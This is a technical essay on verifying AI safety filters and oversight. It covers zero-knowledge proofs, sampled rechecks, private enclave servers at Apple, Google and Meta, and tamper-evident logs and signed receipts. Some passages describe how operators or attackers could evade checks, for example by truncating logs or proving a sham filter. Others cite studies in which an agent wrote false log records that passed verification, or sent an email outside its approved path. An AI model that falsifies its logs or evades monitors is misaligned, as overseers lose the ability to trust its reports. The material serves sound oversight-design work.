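Proving an answer still takes far more computation than producing it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times the GPU time of an ordinary server, with proofs of about 19 megabytes each. Solberg gives an overhead of 41 to 50 times for Sable, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Sable's proofs are about 135 megabytes each and are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that around 20,000 of them would reveal a model's weights, so Sable suits models that anyone can already download.

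Many filters are such models, often smaller than the chatbots they check. If Sable's cost grew in proportion to the model's size and the length of the text, proving that an 8-billion-parameter filter had run on a 1,000-token exchange would cost about 0.4 cents, or $4,000 a day for a service with a million daily exchanges. A bank might accept that cost for mortgage advice, but the provider of a free chatbot probably couldn't.

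Filters also largely avoid one of the technique's biggest problems. These systems prove the output of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, and its choices differ slightly from those of the version that companies normally run. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the first choice of FlashProve's model at every token. One different token can change the rest of a reply. A filter usually gives a score or a short verdict, so small numerical differences should matter only when a text is close to the threshold. The company could also remove the mismatch by running the whole-number version as its actual filter.

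Phones are a long way from producing such proofs. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured about 104 seconds, using 32 processor threads, to prove that GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards, had processed 16 tokens. A filter on a phone would have to read hundreds of tokens.

A mathematical proof that a filter ran can also mislead when the filter's weights are secret. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that the proof shows only that some set of private weights produces the output. A company could publish the fingerprint of a "filter" that approves everything, then give a valid proof that it ran. To prevent this, the company could publish the filter's weights or let an independent tester examine the model behind the fingerprint before anyone relies on it.

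Methods that need less computing power prove only a random part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the server commit to a record of its whole calculation and then reveal randomly chosen pieces. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof with an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. However, the guarantee depends on an assumption about how models behave, and the proof may have to disclose some of the weights. Song's system also samples parts of each reply's calculation, and at its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the work every time and still pass.

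### Rechecking a sample of outputs

The simplest alternative is for an auditor to run the filter again on some of the texts and compare the verdicts. Suppose the auditor picks a random share s of a service's n outputs. If the company skipped the filter once, the auditor catches it with probability s. Each skipped check escapes with probability 1 − s, so if the company skipped k checks and n is large, the chance of catching at least one is

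P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

With a 1% sample, the auditor catches a single skipped check 1% of the time, at least one of 100 skipped checks 63% of the time, and at least one of 300 about 95% of the time. These odds hardly depend on the total number of checks. A company that turns its filter off to save money will soon be caught, but one that turns it off for a single customer on one afternoon probably won't be. Rechecking can detect a skipped filter but can't enforce its use, because the answers have already gone out.

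The formula is valid only if a recheck exposes every skipped check it covers, which isn't true if the company records only "passed" or "blocked". Most texts are harmless, so a company that ran no filter and wrote "passed" every time would nearly always be right. If one output in 1,000 deserved blocking, a recheck would expose the company only if it covered one of those outputs. Recording the filter's exact score solves this, because a score such as 0.0137 is hard to guess without running the filter. The company also has to commit to its scores before it learns which ones the auditor will pick, or it could run the filter on just those.

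Rerunning a model doesn't always give the same result. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different replies, even though the model was set to choose its top-ranked token every time. Computers round off fractions as they add them, so the result can change with the order of the additions, which can depend on what else the server is processing. In *DiFR*'s method, the auditor uses the same random seed as the provider and follows the provider's text token by token. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a full-precision model from a version with its weights compressed to 4 bits.

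Auditing a chatbot this way takes less computation than running it, because the auditor already has the finished text and can process it in one pass. A filter reads finished text in its original check too, so repeating that check takes about as much computation as the first time. Rechecking a 1% sample therefore adds about 1% to the filter's computation, far less than a zero-knowledge proof would add.

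As Song points out, an auditor needs a model's weights, the readable text and the random seed to rerun it. The weights of a downloadable filter are easy to get, and a filter that only gives scores needs no seed, but the text is harder to obtain. If a company rechecked 1% of the exchanges that people had with a model on their phones, someone with 20 exchanges a day would have to hand over about six a month, without choosing which ones.

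## Monitoring on servers whose operators cannot see the data

Rechecking a sample of conversations is an easy way to confirm that a filter ran, but someone has to read them. Apple, Google and Meta have each built a server system designed to prevent anyone, even their own staff, from doing so. All three systems decrypt a request only inside isolated hardware and delete it after replying. The server can run a content check while it has the text, but investigators can't search the text afterwards.

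### Apple's five requirements

Apple says that before it puts a Private Cloud Compute server into use, it photographs the components in high resolution, seals the machine and arms a switch that detects tampering. An outside observer monitors further checks in the data centre, and a server that passes them receives a certificate. Phones refuse to send data to a server without a valid certificate.

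The phone encrypts each request only for servers whose software matches the public log. The server's software deletes the data after each reply and periodically recycles its working memory in case any data remains. Each restart destroys the server's disk encryption key, which makes any data left on the disk unreadable.

Apple derived this design from five requirements, and each one rules out some ordinary kind of oversight.

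| Requirement | What it means | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses personal data only to answer the request, and keeps none of it | Saved prompts and answers, and any search of them after an incident |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, without relying on outside components such as load balancers | Filters or logs that read text on the equipment in front of the server |
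| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no override, even during a serious outage | Logging in to watch an attack, or adding a monitoring tool to a running server |
| Non-targetability | Nobody can single out one person's data without a broad attack on the system | Watching a suspect's account, or counting its refused requests |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run it | Secret filters and secret logs |

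These requirements still allow a filter to read each prompt, refuse the harmful ones and keep none of them afterward. But verifiable transparency could make such a filter easier to attack, because Apple publishes the software and gives researchers tools for running it on a Mac. If the download includes the filter, people can search, without Apple noticing, for wording that gets past it, as they can with a filter on a phone.

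Non-targetability is the biggest obstacle for a safety monitor. Apple hides the sender's identity from its load balancer to stop a skilled attacker who takes over one server from steering a particular person's requests to it. Police who suspected someone of planning a poisoning would need to steer that person's requests in the same way, which the design also prevents.

### Apple's software on Google's machines

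Until June 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on servers Apple built around its own chips. The version on Google Cloud uses Google's machines, with Intel processors, a Google security chip called Titan and, according to NVIDIA, its Blackwell GPUs. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes the platform as joint work by Apple and Google, but only Apple can approve the software.

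To protect against compromised hardware, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system, which should make it harder to substitute another machine. Apple also requires attestation for components that could leak user data to rely on hardware from at least two independent makers. Someone who stole one maker's signing key, as researchers did in 2025, would therefore still need a key from another maker.

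Apple promised to publish all the software, provide research tools and let researchers test live servers through its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws. But it put off the details of the research programme and an updated security guide until later in the year, so the unfinished system had little outside scrutiny when people used it that summer.

The older system has had some outside scrutiny. Apple (2025) published an assurance report from the accountants Ernst & Young on its controls over the system that prepares the servers. The report covers the year to July 2025, before any of the servers were in Google's data centres.

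### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Pixel phones were the first to use it. Google's *Private AI Compute* gives the examples of Magic Cue, which offers timely suggestions, and the Recorder app, which used the system to summarise recordings in more languages than before.

Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine Private AI Compute, and ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on it. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results and describes how a request travels. Enclaves on ordinary processors receive the request and pass it to a machine with Google's own AI chips (TPUs). The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that staff can't open a command line on those machines. Once the model has written an answer, another set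 of enclaves, the AI Safety Modules, checks it against Google's policies and looks for copyrighted material.

At the time of the audit, phones relied on Borg Prime, Google's internal control system, to check the servers' software rather than checking it themselves. Borg Prime checked each enclave's attestation and issued the permits that let it handle private data. Anderson and colleagues concluded that this gives strong protection against a rogue employee. Google as an organisation could still make Borg Prime approve a server that copies everything. The auditors consider some power of this kind unavoidable, since Google also designs the chips that process the readable text.

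They reported 11 problems: three of medium risk, four of low risk and four for information only. Two of the medium-risk problems could have let an attacker overload the service. The third could have caused the system that limits each phone's usage to reveal who sent a request.

A phone needs a token for each session. One of Google's servers issues it after confirming that the phone is genuine and hasn't requested too many. The phone disguises the token before Google signs it, then removes the disguise, so Google can later recognise its own signature but not the token. However, if a phone requests a token when nobody else is using the service and a prompt arrives two seconds later, Google can guess which phone sent it. Google replied that it has too many simultaneous users for such guesses to be reliable, and the auditors understood that a fix was coming.

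Crash reports were another concern because they can contain whatever was in a program's memory. Google had turned off full memory dumps and showed the auditors that deliberately crashing three key programs produced none. Staff could still see error messages, but Google says it removes everything except the fixed wording, so "Could not read request: my doctor says" would become "Could not read request". The auditors could not verify part of this and relied on Google's account.

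In 2025, an auditor could trace the running software only with access to Google's internal systems. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* reports that by September 2026 Google had published a tamper-proof record of its server software, a new technical brief and another audit. It also reports that devices will be able to verify the software before they send anything.

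Google also announced that the system, which had erased everything at the end of each task, will keep a memory between tasks. Each user will have an encrypted database in the cloud, and only that user's devices will hold the keys. When the user makes a request, an enclave will decrypt the database, read the relevant data, add any new information and encrypt it again.

### Meta's Private Processing

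Meta has promised WhatsApp users that it can't read their messages, so an AI feature that sent those messages to an ordinary server would break the promise. Meta's enclave system, Private Processing, lets its models summarise unread messages and suggest wording. *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announces the system's extension to Incognito Chat, a temporary conversation with Meta AI that Meta says nobody else can read.

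The system's technical paper, Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), explains what Meta's engineers can monitor. Programs inside an enclave can export only log messages that match an approved list. That list is part of the software that phones verify, so Meta can't secretly add to it. An enclave can export any log before it creates its encryption keys, because nobody could have sent it private data yet.

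Engineers also receive counts, such as how many requests or errors a program has handled. Outside the enclaves, Meta watches the host machines for logins, newly started programs and changes to the hardware. This could expose an employee who tampers with a server, but it wouldn't reveal what any user is doing.

Meta gives eligible researchers access to its code but keeps its models and their standing instructions private. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), the internet company Cloudflare keeps a public log that includes fingerprints of these instructions. An outsider could therefore tell that Meta had changed the instructions but couldn't read them. Similarly, researchers can confirm that the code sends text to a classifier for harmful prompts but can't test what it blocks.

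Some text also leaves the enclave in readable form. When a question needs current information, the model writes a search query and sends it through Meta's ordinary servers to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, so up to 500 characters could leave per prompt. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries, and users can turn searching off. A conventional text filter could check these queries, but it couldn't link them to an account.

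Two audits of Meta's WhatsApp Private Processing in 2025 found 49 problems, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. NCC Group found 21 and another security company, Trail of Bits, found 28. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rates eight of the 28 as high severity. One of the eight was that an attacker might have been able to reuse an old attestation. Meta's current design prevents this with a nonce from the phone.

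The audit also found that Meta could identify a user by changing the key behind their anonymous credentials to one that nobody else had, since any request made with that key would be theirs. An outside company now distributes the keys so that everyone gets the same ones. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says that Meta has patched the flaws that undermined WhatsApp's privacy, but warns that any input the hardware doesn't measure can become a new one.

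Doubts about the public log arose after those audits. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that in May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log and found that 30 were still at their first entry and ten had never started. Meta describes weekly releases of its basic server software, so some sections should have grown steadily. This suggests that outsiders may have lacked the evidence they needed to check Meta's claims, though TechRepublic notes that it doesn't show Meta could read anyone's chats.

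### What oversight remains possible

A company can still oversee a service like this in several ways. The table includes some that none of these three companies has announced.

| Method | What the operator learns | Can anyone notice repeat misuse by one account? |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier in the enclave, which refuses on the spot | Nothing about the request | No |
| Counts without content | How many requests the service refused | No, only large campaigns |
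| Anonymous tokens | Which devices ask for many tokens | Only heavy use, unless refusals cost tokens |
| Reports from users | Whatever a user chooses to send | Only if a user reports it |
| Release under published rules | The records that meet the rule | Yes, if the enclave can link requests |

eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* reports that Meta AI's guardrails refuse harmful or illegal requests in Incognito Chat. If the filter runs in the enclave, users cannot bypass it by modifying the app, because the app still receives only what the server returns. If Meta removed the filter's code, it would have to log a new version of the software, which outsiders could detect. Outsiders have to rely on Meta's promise that the filter works well, because the model behind it is private.

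The operator could infer the verdict from encrypted traffic without reading it. If the server consulted a second classifier only about suspicious prompts, staff could recognise those prompts by the extra traffic. Meta says it designed the system to prevent this. The length of a reply could also reveal a refusal. Anderson and colleagues point out that Google's encryption hides a message's words but not its length, so if every refusal used the same sentence, an observer might learn to recognise it. Padding replies to standard lengths would help.

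Google designed its system so that nobody in it can tell whether two requests came from the same person. The enclave therefore can't link one refusal to the next, and someone could keep rewording a forbidden question without being noticed.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and refuses 10,000 of them. If requests are independent, the number of refusals will typically vary by about 100 from day to day. An operator who sees only this count would notice an organised campaign that added 2,000 refusals, but not one person who added 50.

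Counts can reveal too much when they cover very few people. If an enclave handled only one request between two readings of its refusal counter, the change would show whether that request was refused. Meta treats its counters as safe because they contain only numbers, and it reviews each one before exporting it. A refusal counter would also need to combine requests from many users.

Google and Meta use anonymous tokens to limit how much people use their services, but a service could also use them to discourage repeated misuse. For example, each phone could get 20 tokens a day and spend one on every request. If the request passes the filter, the enclave would return a fresh token, disguised in the same way as the first. If the filter refuses the request, the phone would not get a token back.

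Someone who kept testing forbidden prompts would run out of tokens after 20 refusals and have to stop. An ordinary user who sent 100 harmless requests a day would lose about one token a day if the filter wrongly refused 1% of them. Nobody would have to know who either person was. However, a determined attacker could buy more phones to get around the limit, and the provider still couldn't report a dangerous user to anyone.

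WhatsApp users can turn on a report that records what they sent to Private Processing, the reply, and the attestation of the server that produced it. This partly addresses a concern about Incognito Chat raised by Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, who told the BBC that there might be no accountability for the AI's answers. If Meta AI recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, there would be no copy of the advice unless the user had kept one.

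However, the report may not settle a dispute. Its listed contents include a signature for the server's software but not for the reply, so Meta could question whether the user had edited the reply. The enclave could fix this by signing a hash of each exchange. Reports are also off by default, and people who get the harmful help they wanted have no reason to send one.

**Release under published rules.** The enclave could save an encrypted copy of each refused prompt under a pseudonym for the account. Its software would give human reviewers the key only when a fixed condition was met, such as ten refusals in a month. Apple's abandoned plan for finding abuse images also used a threshold. Because the rule would be part of the published software, users could find out exactly when someone might read their conversations.

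A higher threshold can greatly reduce the number of innocent people whose prompts are reviewed. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, and each user sends 600 requests a month. With a threshold of five flags a month, about four innocent users in 10,000 would reach it by chance each month. In a service with 100 million users, reviewers would read the private prompts of about 39,000 such people. A threshold of ten would reduce that to about one person every ten months. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a crime novelist or a toxicologist could trigger the same false alarm every day.

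As with Apple's plan, a government could order the company to widen the search, although the published software would reveal the change.

Google's planned memory could link a user's requests, as this method requires. A monitor in the enclave could read the user's earlier context and detect a harmful task spread over a week. But the keys are on the user's own devices, and the user could presumably delete the memory or start an empty one. Linking requests reliably would require a record that users can't erase.

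### Whether safety requires keeping conversations

Companies that run models on ordinary servers usually keep some of what people write. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for developers let it store prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, with exceptions for approved customers. Anthropic's policy was to keep conversations for up to two years if its classifiers had flagged them, and to keep the classifiers' scores for up to seven years.

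The main reason to keep conversations is that some misuse becomes visible only later. If researchers discover a new jailbreak on Friday, a company with 30 days of records can find out who used it during the past month and what they obtained. The operator of a stateless service can block the jailbreak from Friday onwards but has no records with which to find earlier cases. Stored conversations also help a person judge whether a flagged user is a nurse or someone planning to poison another person, and they provide examples for training better filters.

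The opposing argument is that a company can get much of this protection without routinely reading or storing everyone's words. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the team at OpenAI that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, makes this case in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the abstract of a 2026 talk for the computing association USENIX. He rejects the assumption that safety requires broad access to users' data. He argues that encryption, enclaves and attestation can support strong safeguards and that, unlike a written policy, they offer guarantees an outsider can audit. The abstract gives no test results, but it names several difficulties.

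Appeals are hard to review when the company cannot see users' conversations. If a filter wrongly blocks a cancer patient's question about morphine, the company has no record to check. The patient can choose to send the conversation, but would then give up the privacy that the service promised.

Incidents are even harder to handle because engineers can't log in to find out what went wrong. Shalini Sah, who used to work on privacy at WhatsApp, explains in Code Like Girl's *How WhatsApp Built Cloud AI Without Breaking Its Biggest Promise?* that engineers have to decide in advance which diagnostics the system will provide. She thinks this discipline produces better systems. Planning ahead works well for failures engineers expected, but a new kind of attack may leave no trace in the approved diagnostics.

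A company that discovers a flaw in its filter wants to replace the filter within hours, but researchers need time to confirm that the new version doesn't also copy prompts. Withdrawing the old version takes time too. Meta issues a new list of withdrawn software every three hours, but each list stays valid for 24 hours. A dishonest operator could therefore present an old list and keep using the faulty filter for up to a day.

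Anthropic has explored similar technology, partly to protect its models. *Confidential Inference Systems*, which it published with the security firm Pattern Labs in June 2025, describes a system that keeps a customer's data encrypted until it reaches a trusted environment. This environment can also protect the model's weights from someone who breaks into the cloud. As at Meta, keeping the weights secret limits what outsiders can verify.

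A company can also delete the text of prompts and responses and keep only the safety classifier's results. In 2025, Anthropic kept these results even for customers whose contracts barred it from storing their prompts. An account with fifty flagged violations would stand out in such a record, but nobody could check whether the classifier had been right. In an enclave system, keeping these results would cause users to lose some anonymity, because each result would need to be linked to an account.

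Whether it is worthwhile to keep no record of requests depends on what the model can do. A summary of unread family messages is of little use to a criminal, so WhatsApp loses little by not recording it. Records matter more for a model that can plan a cyberattack, because a filter that doesn't retain past requests can't detect an attack split into many harmless-looking ones, however well the enclave protects the filter.

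## Logs that neither side can quietly change

Whoever controls the machine that stores a log can rewrite or delete its entries. Cryptography can let someone else detect these changes, but it can't prevent them.

### A log on a machine that an attacker may take over

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) considers devices such as electronic wallets, which keep a log but only occasionally contact a bank's server. If an attacker breaks into a wallet, the scheme is meant to protect every entry the wallet wrote before the break-in.

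Their scheme starts with a hash chain. Leaving out some details, the device computes a hash for each new entry eᵢ from the entry itself and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Because h₅ depends on h₄, which depends on h₃, and so on, changing an early entry changes every later hash. But an attacker who controls the machine can simply recompute those hashes, so the scheme also uses a secret key that changes after each entry. The device and the server both start with the key K₁. For each entry, the device uses the current key Kᵢ to compute a tag, a short code that nobody can produce without that key:

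tᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, hᵢ)

It stores the tag with the entry, computes the next key, and erases the old one:

Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

A hash is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. An attacker who breaks in after the fifth entry finds K₆ and can compute K₇ and K₈, but can't recover K₅ or any earlier key, so they can't make a valid tag for a changed version of any of the first five entries. The server kept K₁, so it can compute every key and check every tag.

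From the sixth entry onwards, the attacker has all the keys and can write anything. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect these later entries. A patient attacker might leave the old entries alone and add ordinary-looking new ones, so an intact log doesn't prove that the rightful owner still controls the machine.

The scheme also assumes that the device erases each old key. Someone who controls a laptop from the first day could copy K₁ and rewrite the whole log later. Guarding against the laptop's owner would require keeping the keys in a secure chip that computes the tags. Even then, the owner might alter the software that controls what is logged.

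### Three ways to tamper with five entries

Suppose a company laptop runs an AI assistant whose log has five entries:

1. 09:00, the assistant starts
2. 09:04, the filter passes a prompt
3. 09:05, the filter blocks a prompt
4. 09:06, someone switches the filter off
5. 09:07, the local model answers the blocked prompt

An attacker takes over the laptop at 09:08 and finds K₆.

If the attacker changes "blocks" to "passes" in entry 3, the hashes h₃, h₄ and h₅ also change. The attacker can recompute them but not their tags, which need the erased keys K₃, K₄ and K₅, so the server finds three invalid tags.

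The server also detects the removal of entry 3. The old entry 4 is now third in the log, but the device computed its hash from the missing h₃ and its tag with K₄. The server checks the third entry's tag with K₃.

Cutting off entries 4 and 5 is harder to detect. The three remaining entries have correct hashes and tags, because they are exactly what the device wrote. The shortened file can't be told apart, from its contents alone, from the log of a laptop that someone closed at 09:05.

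A hash chain that doesn't use changing keys has a similar weakness at its end. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested one by editing or deleting an entry at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain exposed the change at every position except the last, because no later hash depended on the last entry.

To detect a shortened log, the server needs a record of how many entries the log should have. The device can provide this by regularly sending a signed message with the number of entries and the latest hash. If the server received a count of five at 09:07, a later copy of the log with only three entries is incomplete.

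However, if the last message went out at 09:05, the attacker could cut off entries 4 and 5 and report again that the log has three entries. Making each message a new log entry with its own tag prevents this, because the attacker would need K₄ to add a fourth entry to the shortened log and has only K₆ and later keys. The attacker can still stop sending messages.

### How much can go missing between messages

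Suppose the device sends a message every Δ minutes and the server allows g minutes for delays before it raises an alarm. An attacker can erase everything since the last message and keep the device silent, but the server will notice the silence when the next message is overdue. The longest period that can go unrecorded before the alarm is therefore

L = Δ + g

With a message every five minutes and one minute for delays, L is six minutes. Laptops often lose their connection, so the server might tolerate m missed messages in a row. The period then becomes

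L = (m + 1)Δ + g

If the server tolerates two missed messages, L rises to 16 minutes. Schneier and Kelsey say the designer can adjust this interval based on how often the device is online and how often the designer expects break-ins. A device with a fast, reliable connection should send each entry to the server as it writes it.

During a ten-hour flight without internet access, a laptop can't send log entries to the server, but it can keep adding them to its chain. When it reconnects, the server checks that the new entries follow from the last hash it received and that their tags are correct, which fills the gap of at least ten hours in its record. If someone deleted entries from the end of the chain during the flight, the chain can't continue properly. If the laptop never reconnects, the server can't tell whether it was lost by accident or someone wanted to hide what was on it.

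A developer could limit the gap by having the assistant stop after an hour without contact with the server. As with server approval, someone who can modify the software could get around this limit unless the assistant needs something that the server holds.

### Proving what is in a server's log

The server's log needs protection from the server's operator. A hash chain can provide this, but to confirm that an early entry belongs to a chain of a million, an auditor needs nearly a million later entries or their hashes.

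In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach considered an untrusted server that stores events for many clients. Auditors regularly challenge the server to prove that particular events are still in the log and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. Crosby and Wallach kept these proofs short by arranging the hashes in a tree, now usually called a Merkle tree.

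For a log with eight entries, for example, the server hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes. It hashes those in pairs to get two, then hashes the two together to get a single hash called the root, which changes if any entry changes.

To prove that entry 4 is in the log, the server sends three hashes: one for entry 3, one that covers entries 1 and 2, and one that covers entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 4, combines that hash with these three in turn, and compares the result with the root. The three hashes form an inclusion proof, which grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. A log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

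A consistency proof shows that the server has only added entries. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had four entries. In the eight-entry tree, that old root is the hash covering entries 1 to 4. The server sends the hash covering entries 5 to 8, and the auditor combines the two to get the new root. If the server had changed entry 2 in the meantime, it couldn't find a hash that combined with the old root to give the new one. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

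The best-known use of these proofs is on the web. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and a company that issued a bank's certificate to a criminal would let the criminal impersonate the bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs of certificates that a bank can search for its own name. When someone submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed timestamp. If the operator later can't produce an inclusion proof for that certificate, the timestamp is evidence that the log is faulty or its operator dishonest. The logs can't stop anyone from issuing a bad certificate, but browsers can refuse certificates that aren't in a log, so that a criminal can only use a certificate the bank could find.

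### Witnesses against a log with two versions

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, giving an auditor the root of one that includes an incident and an affected user the root of one that omits it. Both could check proofs against their roots and find nothing wrong, because each log is consistent with itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their standard doesn't solve this problem, so users still have to trust each log's operator.

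The usual remedy is to add witnesses, which are independent organisations that countersign roots. Before signing, a witness checks that the new root is consistent with the last one it accepted from that log. According to the specification *tlog cosignature*, the signature means that this root belonged to the largest consistent version of the log that the witness had observed at the stated time. The witness doesn't have to read any entries, so it can check a log of private data, but it can't tell whether the entries are true. Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* gives the example of a log of firmware, the software built into hardware, where a witness can confirm that everyone has the same log but not that the firmware is legitimate.

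Suppose phones accept a root only if four of five witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. Honest witnesses would refuse, so the operator would need three dishonest ones. If phones required only three signatures, a single dishonest witness could be enough. However, the stricter rule would make phones reject every new root whenever two witnesses were offline.

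### Public logs of server software

The public logs of software on Apple's and Google's private AI servers are meant to prevent a similar deception, in which one user's requests secretly go to a special server that copies them. Other developers can keep such logs with free tools. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes Sigsum, an open-source system for logging signed software fingerprints. Devices that use it reject software that lacks proof of logging, and monitors watch the log for new entries. A thief who steals a developer's signing key has to log malicious software before these devices will accept it, and the developer can then spot the unfamiliar entry.

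Adding such a log can be a small project. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda used fewer than 500 lines of code to add one to a server that hands out encryption keys. Making the log useful takes more work, since someone has to watch it and examine new versions.

### Receipts that both sides sign

In a split deployment, the device and the server both take part in every exchange that crosses the split point. Each can therefore hold evidence against the other. A simple protocol for the nth exchange has four steps:

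1. The device sends the request xₙ with a signed statement, Aₙ = Sign(n, H(xₙ), H(Bₙ₋₁), dₙ). Here Bₙ₋₁ is the server's previous receipt, and dₙ is the latest hash in the device's log.
2. The server checks the signature and adds the statement to its log.
3. The server sends the reply yₙ with a receipt, Bₙ = Sign(n, H(xₙ), H(yₙ), sₙ), where sₙ is the latest hash in the server's log.
4. The device checks the receipt and stores it. Its next request acknowledges the receipt by including its hash, and the server refuses any request that doesn't.

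Suppose exchange 17 contained dangerous medical advice and the company deleted it from the server. The user still has B₁₇, which includes the server's signature on the hash of the reply. If the user deletes the exchange and claims it never happened, the company still has A₁₇, which shows that the user's device sent the request, though not who was typing. The hashes dₙ and sₙ also tie the two logs together, so neither side can rewrite its earlier entries without contradicting what it signed. Schneier and Kelsey proposed a similar exchange of hashes between electronic wallets.

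The final message is a weak point because a device can receive the last reply and never acknowledge it, leaving the server without proof of delivery. A server can also accept a request and send nothing back. The server won't continue without an acknowledgement, so at most one reply is in doubt at any time, but the two parties can't resolve that doubt by themselves.

The receipts need digital signatures. If both sides shared one secret key, as in Schneier and Kelsey's tags, either could have made any receipt, and a court couldn't tell which had. Tags are still useful for narrower jobs. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that runs an agent's tools tags a record of each call with a key that the language model can't access. The model therefore can't forge a record of an email search that never happened, but the program's operator has the key and could.

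*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) extends signed receipts to every outside service an agent uses. In the proposed system, called Sello, the service signs a receipt for each call, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log that witnesses countersign. A company running the agent can't forge these receipts because it doesn't have the services' keys. Figuera says that no services had adopted Sello in 2026, and that they have little reason to while no law requires it.

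### What signed receipts miss

There is no receipt when nothing crosses the split point, such as when a phone's own model answers a question, a user switches off a local filter, or an agent deletes a file on a laptop. The protocol's numbering doesn't reveal these events either, because it covers only shared exchanges.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) sets a stricter standard for agents. Every action of a chosen type must have a log entry that no party, including the operator, can later deny, or alter without detection. Signed receipts meet that standard only for actions that both sides took part in.

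*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented case to show how a complete-looking log can mislead. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one period, the agent's signed, hash-chained log lists three emails with attachments and passes every check, but the firm's mail gateway, which records messages independently, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The signatures show that the three entries came from someone with the agent's signing key, but not that the log is complete. Nobody outside the firm had saved an earlier hash from the log, so the firm could have rewritten the whole chain and signed it again. One clearly unapproved email would disprove the firm's claim, but to prove it, an auditor would need a record certain to include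 every email.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in working software. They added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a programming agent, then made Aider write false records. It left out a model reply in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed the chain's verification because Aider had written the falsehoods before it computed the hashes.

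Dai and colleagues then kept a second ledger outside the program that wrote the log. Comparing the log with this ledger exposed 64 of 66 altered records in one set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. The model provider's stored copies of the calls matched the ledger exactly. This is encouraging for split deployments where the model runs on a server, because the server can provide a second record of everything the model received and wrote. But it can't provide a second record of what happened afterwards on the user's computer.

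Receipts also fail if both sides agree to delete an exchange, because no one else has a copy. The company that runs the server often makes the app as well and may control both signing keys, so it could delete the exchange alone. Witnesses can expose the removal of an entry that an earlier root covered, but they can't expose an exchange that the two sides never logged. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several independent services. A real hotel booking, for example, should leave receipts from both the hotel and the bank.

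A log's operator can also hide receipts without changing them. If the log contains 20 receipts for an agent and the operator returns only 10, those 10 still pass every test. The owner can avoid this by downloading the whole log, or by having services send their receipts to several logs.

### Keeping the content on the device

The server can hold evidence of a conversation without holding the conversation. For each entry x, the device picks a random number r, called a salt, and sends only

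c = H(r, x)

The server adds c to its Merkle tree, while r and x stay on the device. The salt has the same purpose as the secret number in an attested filter's report. Without the salt, a server operator who suspected x was the name of an illness could hash a list of 10,000 illnesses in a fraction of a second and look for a match.

In a dispute, the user can give an investigator r and x for a single entry. The investigator recomputes c and checks its inclusion proof, but learns nothing about the other entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead encrypt each entry with its own key, so an operator can release, for example, three entries out of 1,000. But all the keys in a batch are generated from a single key, and a court that obtained that key could read the whole batch.

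The hash proves when the device committed to some text, but a modified device could have committed to an invented conversation. The server's receipts can expose the invention if the conversation crossed the split point, but there may be no other record of a conversation that stayed on the device.

When the device deletes the content, the server still has proof that an entry existed at a certain time and place in the log, but nobody can recover the text. If the device deletes the salt too, nobody can confirm a guess at the text, even a correct one. This lets someone erase a conversation about an illness without breaking the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, erases the encrypted content of old entries after a set period, keeps their hashes, and adds a new entry to record the erasure.

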